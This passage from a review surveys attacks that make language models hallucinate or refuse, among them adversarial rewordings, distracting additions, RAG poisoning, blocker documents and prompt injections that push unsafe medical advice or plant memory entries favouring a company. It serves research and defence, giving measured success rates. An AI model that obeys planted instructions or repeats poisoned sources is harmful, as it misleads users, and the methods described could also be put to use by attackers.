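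The second stage could teach the model to abstain, but the tests that developers use to compare models discourage it. Most of them give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, which is always at least as good as abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded this way. They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for a guess is then

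p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs three points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

This second half of the theory is an argument about incentives and includes no training experiment to test it. However, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, shows how much models can differ in how often they decline to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and was wrong 75%. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 22% and 24%.

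A model's habit of guessing helps an attacker, because confusing the model then produces wrong answers. If the model abstained whenever it was unsure, the same attack would mostly produce abstentions. Unusual wording can also cause errors by itself. Kalai and colleagues list prompts unlike the training data as a source of error, and suggest that some models may answer incorrectly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

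### Nonsense tokens

In *LLM Lies* (October 2023), Yao, Ning and colleagues used an early targeted attack with highly unusual wording to make two small chat models state falsehoods the researchers had written in advance, such as that Donald Trump won the 2020 US presidential election. Like GCG, the attack uses gradients to find token swaps that make a chosen reply more probable. One version replaces a few tokens in a real question, and the other starts from twenty random tokens. People then judged whether the model's reply matched the chosen falsehood.

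| Starting point | Vicuna-7B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A real question | 92.31% | 53.85% |
| Random tokens | 80.77% | 30.77% |

On LLaMA-2, random 30-token prompts raised the success rate to 65.38%. All these percentages are multiples of 1/26, so the test set probably had only 26 questions.

The search often worked by inserting part of the wrong answer into the question. It inserted pieces of Napoleon's name to make Vicuna name him as the sixteenth US president, and "Barry" to make it name Barry Diller as the founder of Apple. The version that started from real questions limited only how many tokens could change, so the meaning could change too. One question changed from when the Second World War started to where it started, and another, about raisins, no longer mentioned drying the fruit.

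The experiment by Yao and colleagues supports the claim that a search with access to a small model's weights can force the model to output a chosen sentence. Jailbreak searches force a phrase of agreement in much the same way. Neither result explains why a model invents things in reply to an ordinary question. Yao and colleagues' conclusion that hallucination may be a fundamental feature of language models is broader than their experiment supports.

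They also used Vicuna's output probabilities to measure how uncertain it was about the first token of its reply. A rule to refuse above a certain level of uncertainty blocked 61.5% of the altered questions and 46.1% of the random prompts, but none of the ordinary questions. Without the rule, Vicuna answered the blocked prompts despite its uncertainty.

### When a different answer is a mistake

If someone changes a question, the right answer may change as well. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, sort earlier attacks by this problem, using a question about the value of p in 24 = 2p:

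- A gibberish attack scatters meaningless characters through the question. The reply may well be wrong, but few real users write like that.
- A trivial attack tells the model to respond falsely. A false reply is then what the user asked for.
- A meaning-shift attack changes the task, for instance to 24 = 3p. The answer 8 is now correct.

They put BEAST in the last group, and its suffixes did sometimes add new requests. This matters little for a jailbreak, because the content is forbidden however the user obtained it. But a model that states a falsehood on request has obeyed its user, so the reply is not evidence of how reliable the model is.

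Liang and colleagues therefore accept an altered question only if it meets five conditions:

1. The original and the altered question each imply the other.
2. The altered question adds no information beyond the original and its answer options.
3. It leaves out nothing essential.
4. It keeps the meaning.
5. It has the same correct answer.

The fifth condition is enough to decide whether a different answer is a mistake. The others keep the altered question close to something an honest user might have typed. In effect, they bring back the requirement from image classification that the altered input stay close to the original, but in meaning rather than in pixels.

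### Rewording a multiple-choice question

SECA, which stands for Semantically Equivalent and Coherent Attacks, looks for a harmful rewording that passes this test. Let x₀ be the original question and y* a wrong answer option chosen in advance. The search tries to

maximise log P(y* | x), subject to x being equivalent to x₀ and coherent.

It repeats four steps:

1. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, writes several rewordings of each question on the current list.
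2. The program discards any rewording that makes the wrong option no more probable than the best one so far.
3. A stronger model, GPT-4.1-Mini, checks the rest against the five conditions.
4. The program keeps the most effective rewordings for the next round.

The search needs the target model's token probabilities but not its weights. The candidate questions read like ordinary English because a language model writes each one.

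Liang and colleagues tested SECA on 347 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They kept only questions for which all the target models assigned the highest probability to the correct option. They used the most probable wrong option as y*. An attack succeeded if, at least once in thirty tries, the model chose a wrong option and then gave an explanation that GPT-4.1 judged false or unfaithful to the question.

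| Model | Original question | SECA | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.20% | 80.29% | 6.26% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.52% | 81.24% | 9.86% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.19% | 36.86% | 0.57% |

The first column is high because thirty tries give a model many chances to fail. If every question had the same chance of failure on each try, 48.20% would correspond to about 2.2% per try and 80.29% to about 5.3%. The true per-try averages are probably higher, since failures tend to cluster on certain questions. SECA adds the difference between the columns, about 18 to 32 percentage points.

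GCG did worse than no attack at all. It starts by adding a nonsense suffix, which lowered the probability of the chosen wrong option so much that the search never brought it back to its original level. GCG's poor result is partly due to this starting point, so outperforming it is only weak evidence of SECA's quality.

On the other four models, including GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano, failure rates on the original questions were mostly below 10%. SECA raised the rates by at least 20 percentage points on most subjects, but by less on subjects that mainly test recall, such as law and philosophy. The successful rewordings were usually longer than the originals and used a more varied vocabulary. Liang and colleagues suggest that the extra wording may obscure the question's meaning.

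SECA is a targeted attack, although its purpose is to cause hallucinations. Its search pushes the model towards one particular wrong option, but Liang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model chooses any incorrect option. They leave untargeted versions to future work.

SECA's weak point is its check that a rewording keeps the question's meaning. Its rewordings had an equivalence error of zero, but the same model both approved them and measured the error. When two people reviewed a sample of the model's decisions, one agreed with 77% of its approvals and the other with 68%. A rewording that accidentally changes the question is also more likely to make a wrong option probable, so the search may favour the rewordings that the checker wrongly approves. Some of SECA's successes therefore probably come from changed questions, and its real success rates are probably somewhat lower.

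### Rewording a question about a supplied text

In August 2026, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio applied the same idea to RAG systems in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*. An intrinsic hallucination departs from the text supplied to the model. They held that text fixed and changed only the question, so any new error comes from how the model reads the text rather than from a failed search or a planted document.

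They adapted several attacks, including two versions of SECA. The first, for models that reveal their token probabilities, searches for a rewording that produces a fixed reply, "Unable to answer". The second, for closed models, uses a judge model to score each reply for signs of unfaithfulness and keeps the rewording whose reply scores highest. Because it has no target reply, the second version is the kind of untargeted attack that Liang and colleagues had left for later.

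The table shows how often the untargeted version turned a faithful answer into an unfaithful one. FailSafeQA contains long financial documents, ANAH-v2 covers general topics, and the part of FaithEval that the researchers used contains deliberately false passages.

| Model | FailSafeQA | ANAH-v2 | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.0% | 14.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 25.0% | 22.0% | 52.3% |
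| GPT-5-mini | 25.0% | 24.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-chat | 16.3% | 10.0% | 56.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 57.1% |

In the FaithEval column, unlike the others, a faithful answer repeats a falsehood from the passage, so a model can "fail" by giving the true answer from its training. That is a fault in a system that has to stick to its documents, but the user may end up better informed. Sharma and colleagues take their headline figure from this set, where GPT-5-mini's share of faithful answers fell from 72% to 22%. The drop on the financial documents, from 94% to 72%, is a better guide to how often rewording misleads a user.

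Even that figure includes replies that mislead nobody, because the researchers count it as a failure when a model hedges or claims to have too little information. Such replies made up 22.7% of the successful attacks in the table's experiments. Refusing to answer a question whose answer is in the text is unhelpful, but Kalai and colleagues would rank it above a confident error. Faulty reasoning from the text was more common, at 28.7%, while 10.7% of failures included unsupported or invented content. A failure could have several labels or none, and these figures imply that at least 19% had none of the researchers' five labels.

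Their checks on the judge are fairly reassuring. Two people reviewed 150 examples, and the researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge scored 0.80 and 0.86 on whether a reply was unfaithful, but only 0.68 and 0.64 on whether two questions were equivalent, which was also harder to establish with SECA.

The comparison is with the original wording, so it doesn't separate the effect of the search from the effect of rewording in general. If casually paraphrasing a question about a financial report caused nearly as many errors, the problem would be more serious for ordinary users and the attack less impressive.

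### Irrelevant distractions

A simpler method leaves the question unchanged and adds irrelevant text. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) introduces CatAttack, a method that searches for short texts that cause mathematical errors in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

Attacking a reasoning model directly is slow and expensive, so the researchers began with a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o added text to each problem, DeepSeek V3 tried to solve it, and a judge model compared the result with the correct answer. GPT-4o could revise a problem up to twenty times. Of the 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 had originally solved, it got 574 wrong after GPT-4o altered them. The researchers then gave these 574 altered problems to DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model from the same company, and it got 114 wrong.

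They then checked the 114 by hand. Only 60% kept the original meaning, and R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those. So about 55 of the apparent successes, fewer than half, were mistakes by the model. The other 40% changed the meaning even though GPT-4o's instructions required it to leave the original question intact and to criticise its own changes, which shows how easily an automated attack can end up changing the task.

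Rajeev and colleagues took three additions from the genuine cases, each of which could be added to any problem: advice about saving money, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question asking whether the answer could be around 175. They tested them on 225 new problems with R1 and a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. The table shows the error rate as a multiple of the rate without any addition.

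| Addition | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about saving | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Suggested number | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The last row is the basis for the paper's claim that the additions triple the error rate, from 1.50% to 4.50% on R1 and to 8.00% on the Qwen model. But that row counts a problem as failed if any of the three additions led to a wrong answer, so the model has three chances to fail. If 1.50% is the error rate for a single attempt, three independent attempts at the plain problem would include a mistake about 4.4% of the time. The real figure would be lower because mistakes tend to recur on the same problems, but much of the apparent tripling could come from the extra attempts.

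The rows for single additions are the fairer comparison. On R1, the most effective addition doubled the error rate to about 3%. The fact about cats had no effect, although the paper's summary says that this fact more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. With 225 problems, the difference between 1.5% and 3% is three or four problems. Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLMs* describes a larger test on 1,000 GSM8K problems, in which some models became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly. That could still be a small change, since a 700% increase would raise an error rate of 0.5% to 4%.

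All three additions would fail SECA's second condition because they add information. They don't change the correct answer, though, so any other answer is still wrong. The suggested number is more relevant than the other two additions. In one geometry problem, R1 first answered 61. With the suggestion added, it ran into contradictions, wrote that the problem hinted at 175, and gave 175 as its answer. An attacker who chose the number deliberately would be making a targeted attack.

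R1 used 2,346 tokens on the plain version of that problem and 16,420 on the altered one. Across the test, its replies were more than 1.5 times as long in 28.0% of cases and more than four times as long in 4.8%. OpenAI's o1 exceeded those lengths in 26.4% and 1.3% of cases. Reply lengths vary from one attempt to the next, so the additions don't explain all of the increase. But operators pay for every token, and on a strong model, this attack may do more harm by wasting computation than by causing wrong answers.

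### A false detail in the question

The fourth method puts a falsehood into the question. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient histories, which physicians checked. Each history contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. They gave the histories to six models under three conditions, collecting 5,400 replies, and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

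The models accepted invented details at rates from 50% to 82%. Medical Economics (2025) reported that a distilled version of DeepSeek was the worst, at over 80%, and GPT-4o the best. In one of the three conditions, the researchers added a prompt designed to reduce hallucinations, which lowered the average rate from 66% to 44% and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. This suggests that the models could often tell that something was wrong but didn't mention it unprompted.

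Every history contained an invented detail, so the study couldn't measure how often the warning makes a model doubt a real finding. A model that dismissed a rare disease as made up would mislead a doctor asking about it.

These replies are harder to classify than a wrong answer in mathematics. The prompt doesn't ask for a falsehood, so a model that elaborates on one isn't simply following instructions. But its mistake is to accept what the prompt says, and there is no correct version of the question for comparison. The best reply would point out that the test or disease is unknown. The attack is targeted in a broad sense, because the researchers chose the false detail and left the model to fill in the rest.

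*AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, Mount Sinai's statement about its own study, warns that one misleading phrase can lead to an entirely wrong answer. The study's measure doesn't show that the whole answer is wrong, because a model can describe an invented blood test and still recommend sensible treatment. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, classes the study among those that don't imitate real-world use, because the misrepresentation was intentional. People have little reason to deceive their own medical chatbot, but a tired doctor can misremember the name of a test, or a patient can repeat something invented that they read online, and a model that goes along with the mistake makes it seem more credible.

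### How far this applies to newer models

None of these experiments included the strongest models from late 2026, and nonsense tokens are the attack least likely to work on those models. The method of Yao and colleagues requires access to the model's weights, and its high success rates come from two chat models from 2023. When Sharma and colleagues restricted GCG to replacements that kept the question's meaning, it succeeded at most 27.3% of the time on any of the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models they tested, and often hardly at all. That restriction explains some of the drop from Yao and colleagues' rates.

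The evidence for rewording is stronger, because it worked on GPT-5 models and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without access to their weights. Sharma and colleagues found no general relation between a model's size and its resistance, although larger Llama models usually answered the original questions more faithfully. They describe the models they tested as smaller and non-reasoning, and neither their tests nor SECA's show whether the largest reasoning models fail in the same way.

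Model size seems to help more against false information than against rewording. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* summarises a 2026 study by Omar, Sorin, Wieler and colleagues, who tested 20 models on medical misinformation in 3.4 million runs. Larger models tended to be less susceptible, but there were enough exceptions that the researchers also stress safety training. Size may help more here because spotting an invented disease depends on medical knowledge, which larger models have more of, while rewording exploits how a model reads a question it could otherwise answer.

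The results for R1 suggest that attacks have little effect on problems well within a model's ability. R1 solved 98.5% of the plain problems, and no single distraction lowered that below about 97%. Similarly, SECA raised the failure rate least on questions where a model mainly had to recall a fact. More problems are well within a stronger model's ability, so error rates from old test questions probably overstate the danger to it. On problems near the limit of its ability, a reworded question or a suggested answer may still cause a mistake.

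How a model is trained to handle uncertainty may matter as much as how capable it is. An attack that makes a model unsure would presumably cause many more wrong answers in a model that rarely abstains, like o4-mini, than in one that abstains half the time, like gpt-5-thinking-mini. A good test on current models would compare the original questions with both ordinary paraphrases and optimised rewordings, and count wrong answers separately from abstentions.

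## Causing wrong answers through the sources a model reads

A user who asks an honest question can get a false answer if an attacker has tampered with the material the model reads. The attacker only needs a way to add text to something the model will consult, such as a wiki, a review site or a company's files, and doesn't need access to the model or the conversation. Unlike someone who rewords their own question, this attacker misleads another person and can profit from the error.

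The planted text may be a false statement or an instruction. An attacker might write on a page that a healthy company is bankrupt, and the model repeats this because it treats its documents as evidence. Or the page might contain an instruction to recommend a certain product, which is called an indirect prompt injection.

False documents and injected instructions exploit different weaknesses. Models often follow a coherent, authoritative document even when it contradicts what they learned in training. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that this is normally useful, because the document may be more recent. A model that repeats a false document is therefore using its sources as intended, whereas a model that follows instructions in a web page is obeying someone with no authority to instruct it. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* explains that attackers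 can hide such instructions in invisible characters, metadata or images. A false statement can be left visible because it looks like any other text.

### How PoisonedRAG works

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, planted false statements in the databases of RAG systems. The attacker chooses a question Q and a wrong answer R. For example, Q could ask who runs OpenAI, and R could be Tim Cook, then the head of Apple. The planted text has to meet two conditions:

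- **Retrieval:** the text's embedding is so close to the question's that the software includes it among the k texts it fetches.
- **Generation:** a model that reads only this text answers Q with R.

The two can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, but it contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text from two parts, S for retrieval and I for generation:

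1. GPT-4 writes I, a passage of about thirty words that supports the wrong answer. In the example, it reported that Tim Cook had joined OpenAI as its chief executive.
2. A model answers Q with I as its only context. If the answer isn't R, GPT-4 writes another passage, up to a limit of fifty. On average this took fewer than three attempts.
3. The attacker puts S in front of I. The simplest choice for S is the question itself. An attacker with the retrieval model's weights can optimise S instead, but this made little difference to the success rate.

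The attacker does not need to read the database or query the system. The researchers planted five malicious texts for each of 100 questions per database, and counted an attack as successful when the reply contained the attacker's chosen answer.

| Database | Genuine texts | Success with PaLM 2 | Success with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93% |
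| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 92% |

In a larger database of 21 million passages from Wikipedia, the rates were between 94% and 100%.

Tests on Natural Questions show why the attack needs both the question and the false passage. When the planted texts contained only the question, the software nearly always fetched them, but the model gave the attacker's chosen answer just 3% of the time. When they contained only the false passage, the software fetched about half of them and the attack succeeded 69% of the time. An instruction that included the question and told the model to give the wrong answer succeeded 62% of the time. The false statements did better than the instruction partly because the software fetched them more often.

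Five planted texts among millions could mislead the model because the software fetched only five texts per question. The model therefore usually read almost nothing except the attacker's texts and had hardly any true evidence to contradict them. The size of the database gave little protection, since the software fetched at least 95% of the planted texts even among 21 million passages. The attack's success rate fell when the software fetched more than five texts. It was also lower, between 52% and 72%, against an agent that could search several times before answering.

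The attack also assumes that the attacker knows how the user will word the question, but it still succeeded between 79% and 93% of the time when GPT-4 paraphrased the questions.

### One planted text against newer models

An attack is harder and more realistic when a single false text has to compete with true ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which allows the attacker only one text per question. In it, the attacker writes that the many sources giving the correct answer are outdated and that the latest data support the wrong answer. When the model then reads the true documents, they match this description of outdated sources.

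In August 2026, Zhurekbay and colleagues compared several such attacks on newer models. The software fetched five texts, and the attacker could plant one text of up to 100 words. The researchers used only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. The table gives the success rates on Natural Questions. In the last column, the planted text names the correct answer, calls it a common misconception and invents a reason for the mistake.

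| Model | Plain false statement | Instruction | "Older sources are outdated" | "Common misconception" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 50% | 77% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 41% | 44% | 55% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 84% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 92% | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 54% | 76% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49% | 34% | 60% | 60% |

The PoisonedRAG method, which uses a plain false statement, still worked on about half of the questions for most models when limited to one text instead of five. Explaining away the correct answer made the text more convincing. When the researchers removed that explanation from the texts in the last column, average success across three databases and four models fell from about 75% to 58%.

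GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable than the older GPT-4o to every attack in the table. GPT-5.5 resisted instructions in documents much better than GPT-5.2 but did only slightly better against the claim that older sources were outdated. This may be because developers have trained models to ignore such instructions, which doesn't help when a document contains only statements.

These percentages could be too high, because a reply counts as a success if the wrong answer appears anywhere in it, even if the model mentions the false claim only to reject it. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) used a stricter measure, in which a judge model counted an attack as successful only if the reply gave the wrong answer and did not give the correct one. On GPT-5-mini, the "outdated" text succeeded on 81.9% of the questions that the system had otherwise answered correctly, close to the 83% in the table. A plain false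 passage succeeded 49.3% of the time when the software fetched it, compared with 50% in the table. The looser measure therefore seems to have inflated the results only slightly for this model, though it may inflate them more for models that discuss conflicts between their sources.

Korn's main purpose was to compare ways of organising the same model. He planted one text for each of 921 questions and ran GPT-5-mini in four designs:

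| Design | Plain false passage | "Older sources are outdated" |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch ten texts and answer | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agent that can search again | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| One agent per text, followed by a debate | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Code that sorts and compares about 2,600 texts | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The rates for plain passages are lower partly because Korn didn't add the question to the start of them, so in most designs the software fetched them only about 61.5% of the time. The debating agents' result is hard to interpret because they failed to answer 41.4% of questions even without an attack. The last design did best against the stronger attack, but the experiment can't show whether this was because it compared sources more carefully or because the false text was one of thousands. Reading more sources doesn't help if none of them covers the subject truthfully.

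Korn also examined whether users were warned. In the ordinary design, the judge classified 7.5% of cases as ones where the model gave the correct answer and pointed out the conflict. The true figure is probably about half that, since only 48.5% of such verdicts matched a person's.

Better reasoning can help the attacker. *InceptionRAG* (2026) spreads false evidence over several linked documents, so the model must combine them to reach the wrong answer. The attack succeeded on 88% of questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% with the much smaller Llama-2-7B, which often failed to make the connection. These two models differ in more than size, but Grok 4 Fast, a reasoning model, was also misled 83.6% of the time. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), another test of planted documents, the attack's success rate ranged from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4. None of these tests included the strongest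 models from late 2026.

### Instructions in medical conversations

Lee, Jun and colleagues tested whether hidden instructions could make chatbots recommend dangerous treatments (*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, JAMA Network Open, December 2025). They ran 216 conversations across twelve medical scenarios and three small commercial models, with three conversations under attack and three without for each combination of scenario and model.

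In each dialogue, a simulated patient described a complaint, answered the model's questions and asked for a treatment. A program added the attacker's instruction to that last request, and the attack succeeded if the model's next recommendation was unsafe. In the milder scenarios, the instruction used the patient's details to promote red ginseng or an opioid. In the most dangerous ones, it also supplied invented research or guidelines as evidence.

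The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations, or 94.4%. Without it, the models made the unsafe recommendation in four of 108. The attack worked every time on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. It failed in six of 36 conversations with Claude 3 Haiku, including all three about giving thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. When the patient later asked follow-up questions, the bad advice persisted in 69.4% of the attacked conversations.

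The paper gives success rates of 91.7% (33 of 36) for the most harmful scenarios and 93.3% (42 of 45) for the next most harmful. These figures are probably swapped, since the paper lists five scenarios in the first group and four in the second, with nine attacked conversations per scenario. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

In October 2025, the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on larger models, five times each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so four times out of five. None did so without the attack. The attack can therefore work on large models, but fifteen conversations about one drug are too few to tell how often it works.

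In both experiments, the instruction was part of the user's message. The researchers imagined something like a malicious browser extension changing the message before it reached the model. Putting the instruction in the user's message may have raised the success rates, because the model had more reason to trust it there than on a web page. The success rates are also less worrying than they look, because an attacker who controls the patient's browser could probably just change the reply on the screen.

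Models can also repeat false medical claims without any instruction to do so. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026) describes a study in The Lancet Digital Health in which nine leading models sometimes repeated false claims from realistic hospital notes and social media posts. An attacker may even corrupt a model's training data before anyone uses the model. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises an experiment in which a small amount of medical misinformation in the training data was enough to produce harmful models.

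### Planted claims outside the laboratory

In early 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily he could get commercial chatbots to repeat a false claim. He published a page on his personal website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that ChatGPT and Google repeated the claim within 24 hours. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the page took twenty minutes to write, and Anthropic's Claude was the only chatbot that wasn't fooled.

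Germain used only a false statement and gave the chatbots no instruction. He chose an easy subject, though. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's search trend for it is a flat line, so hardly any other page would compete with his. In Korn's experiment, by contrast, the true answer was always among the texts the software would normally fetch. Germain's test shows how a chatbot behaves when the attacker is practically the only source, as might happen with a new product or a little-known person.

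Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then published an article that ranked herself first, but the chatbot continued to name Germain. He suspects his claim had more support because other pages had repeated it, including his own BBC article, which said it was untrue. If he is right, exposing a falsehood can make it more prominent in the sources a model finds, but he is guessing from a single failed attempt.

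Germain says companies use the same method for profit. He found AI answers that drew on a company's fake study of a medical product, and others that relied on sponsored content for financial advice. He also cites a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for the best product of some kind cited a blog post where a company ranked itself first.

Microsoft (2026) also found companies giving instructions to users' AI assistants. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a message already typed in. The message contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. An assistant with a memory can store this as the user's own preference and apply it weeks later in unrelated conversations.

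Over sixty days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different messages of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real businesses, in fields that included health, finance, law and security software. Free tools make such buttons easy to add. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, but gives no success rates, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The report therefore shows that companies try to bias assistants, but not how many users received worse advice as a result.

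### Making a system refuse to answer

An attacker can also plant a text that stops a system from answering. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) calls this jamming and the planted text a blocker document. Jamming harms availability, even though the service otherwise works normally.

Like a PoisonedRAG text, the blocker starts with the question so that the software fetches it. The simplest way to write the rest is to instruct the model to ignore the other documents and say that it doesn't know. This worked on up to 90% of questions, depending on the model and the database, but it relies on the model obeying instructions in its documents.

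The researchers also developed a method without instructions. It starts with fifty exclamation marks and repeats three steps:

1. Pick one position at random and try 32 other tokens there.
2. Put each version in the database and ask the system the question.
3. Keep the version whose reply is closest in meaning to a chosen refusal.

The resulting string is meaningless but makes the model refuse to answer. The method jammed 28% to 73% of questions across six small and medium-sized models. The attacker has to query the system many times and edit the document between queries, and strings made for one model rarely worked on others. Against GPT-4o, the method jammed only one of ten questions.

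A refusal can be more useful to the attacker than a falsehood. Shafran and colleagues suggest that a business might use refusals to suppress bad reviews, or someone with a criminal record might use them to stop a chatbot from mentioning it. Refusals are harder to catch than false answers because chatbots often say "I don't know" anyway, and the reply gives the user little to check.

They also found that models with higher scores on a safety benchmark were easier to jam, perhaps because such models refuse more readily. Models that follow the advice to abstain when unsure may therefore be easier for an attacker to silence.

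### Who gains from a false answer

Most people with a reason to plant false information need a particular falsehood, so their attacks would be targeted. A company that wants customers needs an assistant to recommend its own product, since a random recommendation could easily go to a competitor. Zou and colleagues mention attackers who want an assistant to favour one brand or to say falsely that a company faces bankruptcy. Wang and colleagues add attackers who want to sway public opinion by having a model promote certain views.

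Fewer people would benefit from arbitrary wrong answers. A competitor of the chatbot's operator might, because frequent errors would drive users away. So might someone who wants people to stop trusting a public information service. Someone who wants to hide the truth about one subject might also benefit, since any false answer or refusal would keep the chatbot from revealing it.

Laboratory experiments can't show which aim is more common, because researchers choose the goal themselves. A specific falsehood in a planted document doesn't prove that the attacker needed that one, because the attacker has to write a specific claim even if any other false claim would have worked equally well.

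The cases outside the laboratory are better evidence, and they suggest that the attackers' aims are targeted. All 31 companies in Microsoft's report wanted assistants to favour them, and the companies that Germain describes were promoting their own products. But Microsoft was counting attempts at promotion, so its sample could hardly have included sabotage, and Germain was following a tip from an expert on search engine marketing. Untargeted attacks would also be harder to notice, because a random error looks like an ordinary hallucination, while a promotional claim points to the company that benefits. These cases are good evidence that businesses plant particular claims for profit, but they don't show what share of all attempts to mislead models is targeted.

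Many of these claims are also biased rather than plainly false. A request to remember a company as a trusted source contains no checkable fact, and a company that ranks itself first may believe the ranking. The fake study of a medical product is a clearer case of induced false output. Defenders who look only for factual errors would catch the fake study but miss most of what Microsoft found.

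## Which defences stop leaks and which stop wrong answers

Software can often stop a leak without understanding the data, because it only has to check where the data is going and who may see it. Stopping a wrong answer requires a person or a program to find out the right one. Many defences against leaks therefore don't improve accuracy, and some make answers worse.

### Changes to training

Deduplication removes repeated passages from the training data. Models reproduce such passages more reliably, as the Enron experiment showed. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) also reports that reproduction rises sharply with repetition, but the number of copies at which this happens varies substantially between models and between training runs. A developer therefore can't treat any particular number as safe. Deduplication also leaves one copy of everything,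 and a program that looks for exact copies will miss a letter quoted with small changes.

Deduplication does little to prevent wrong answers, though it can weaken an attack that repeats one falsehood many times in the training data, unless the attacker rewords each copy.

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any single record, even one that appears only once. Let D and D′ be two training datasets that differ in one record, and let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

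Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε limits how much including the record in the data can raise the probability of any outcome, and δ is a small extra allowance. The model's replies depend on the training data only through the trained model, so the same limit applies to them.

Suppose a model trained without Alice's record would produce her Social Security number with probability one in a million. Under differential privacy, ignoring δ, adding her record can raise this to at most 2.7 in a million if ε = 1, but to about 2.2% if ε = 10. If the data contain five copies of her record, ε = 2 protects her only as well as ε = 10 would with a single copy, so developers still need to remove duplicates.

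The noise that differential privacy adds to hide individual records also makes the model less accurate. *VaultGemma* (2025) introduced what was then the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with differential privacy. Its developers detected no memorised text but report that models trained this way are still less useful than ordinary ones. Differential privacy stopped the decoy attack by Al Mamun and colleagues from making a model produce the secret directly.

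Differential privacy may also make a model hallucinate more. The training procedure doesn't distinguish between a private phone number and a useful fact that appears in only one document, so it limits what the model learns from either. A model that hasn't learned the fact may give a false answer. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) is named after a conflict of this kind. But the same limit applies to false records that an attacker adds to the training data, so differential privacy gives some protection against a small number of them.

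Developers use unlearning to try to remove chosen text from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. They usually train the model a little further to make that text less probable. It is hard to show that the text is gone, because unlearning could only hide it, as ChatGPT's chat training did, so developers need to test the model with several kinds of attack. They can also try to make the model unlearn a known falsehood, but unless it learns the correct fact instead, it may make a different mistake.

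None of these methods affects what a model reads in its context. A model that reveals nothing about its training data can still copy out a system prompt or repeat a claim from a planted web page.

Training a model to abstain when it is unsure reduces wrong answers, whether or not an attacker caused the uncertainty. In OpenAI's comparison, the model that declined about half the questions gave far fewer wrong answers than the one that almost always answered, though the two also differ in other ways. Abstention helps only if the model is unsure, and a planted document can make it confident in a false answer by giving it apparent evidence. Prompts can also reduce wrong answers. A warning lowered the error rate on the clinical histories with invented details, but many errors remained.

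### Filters on the input

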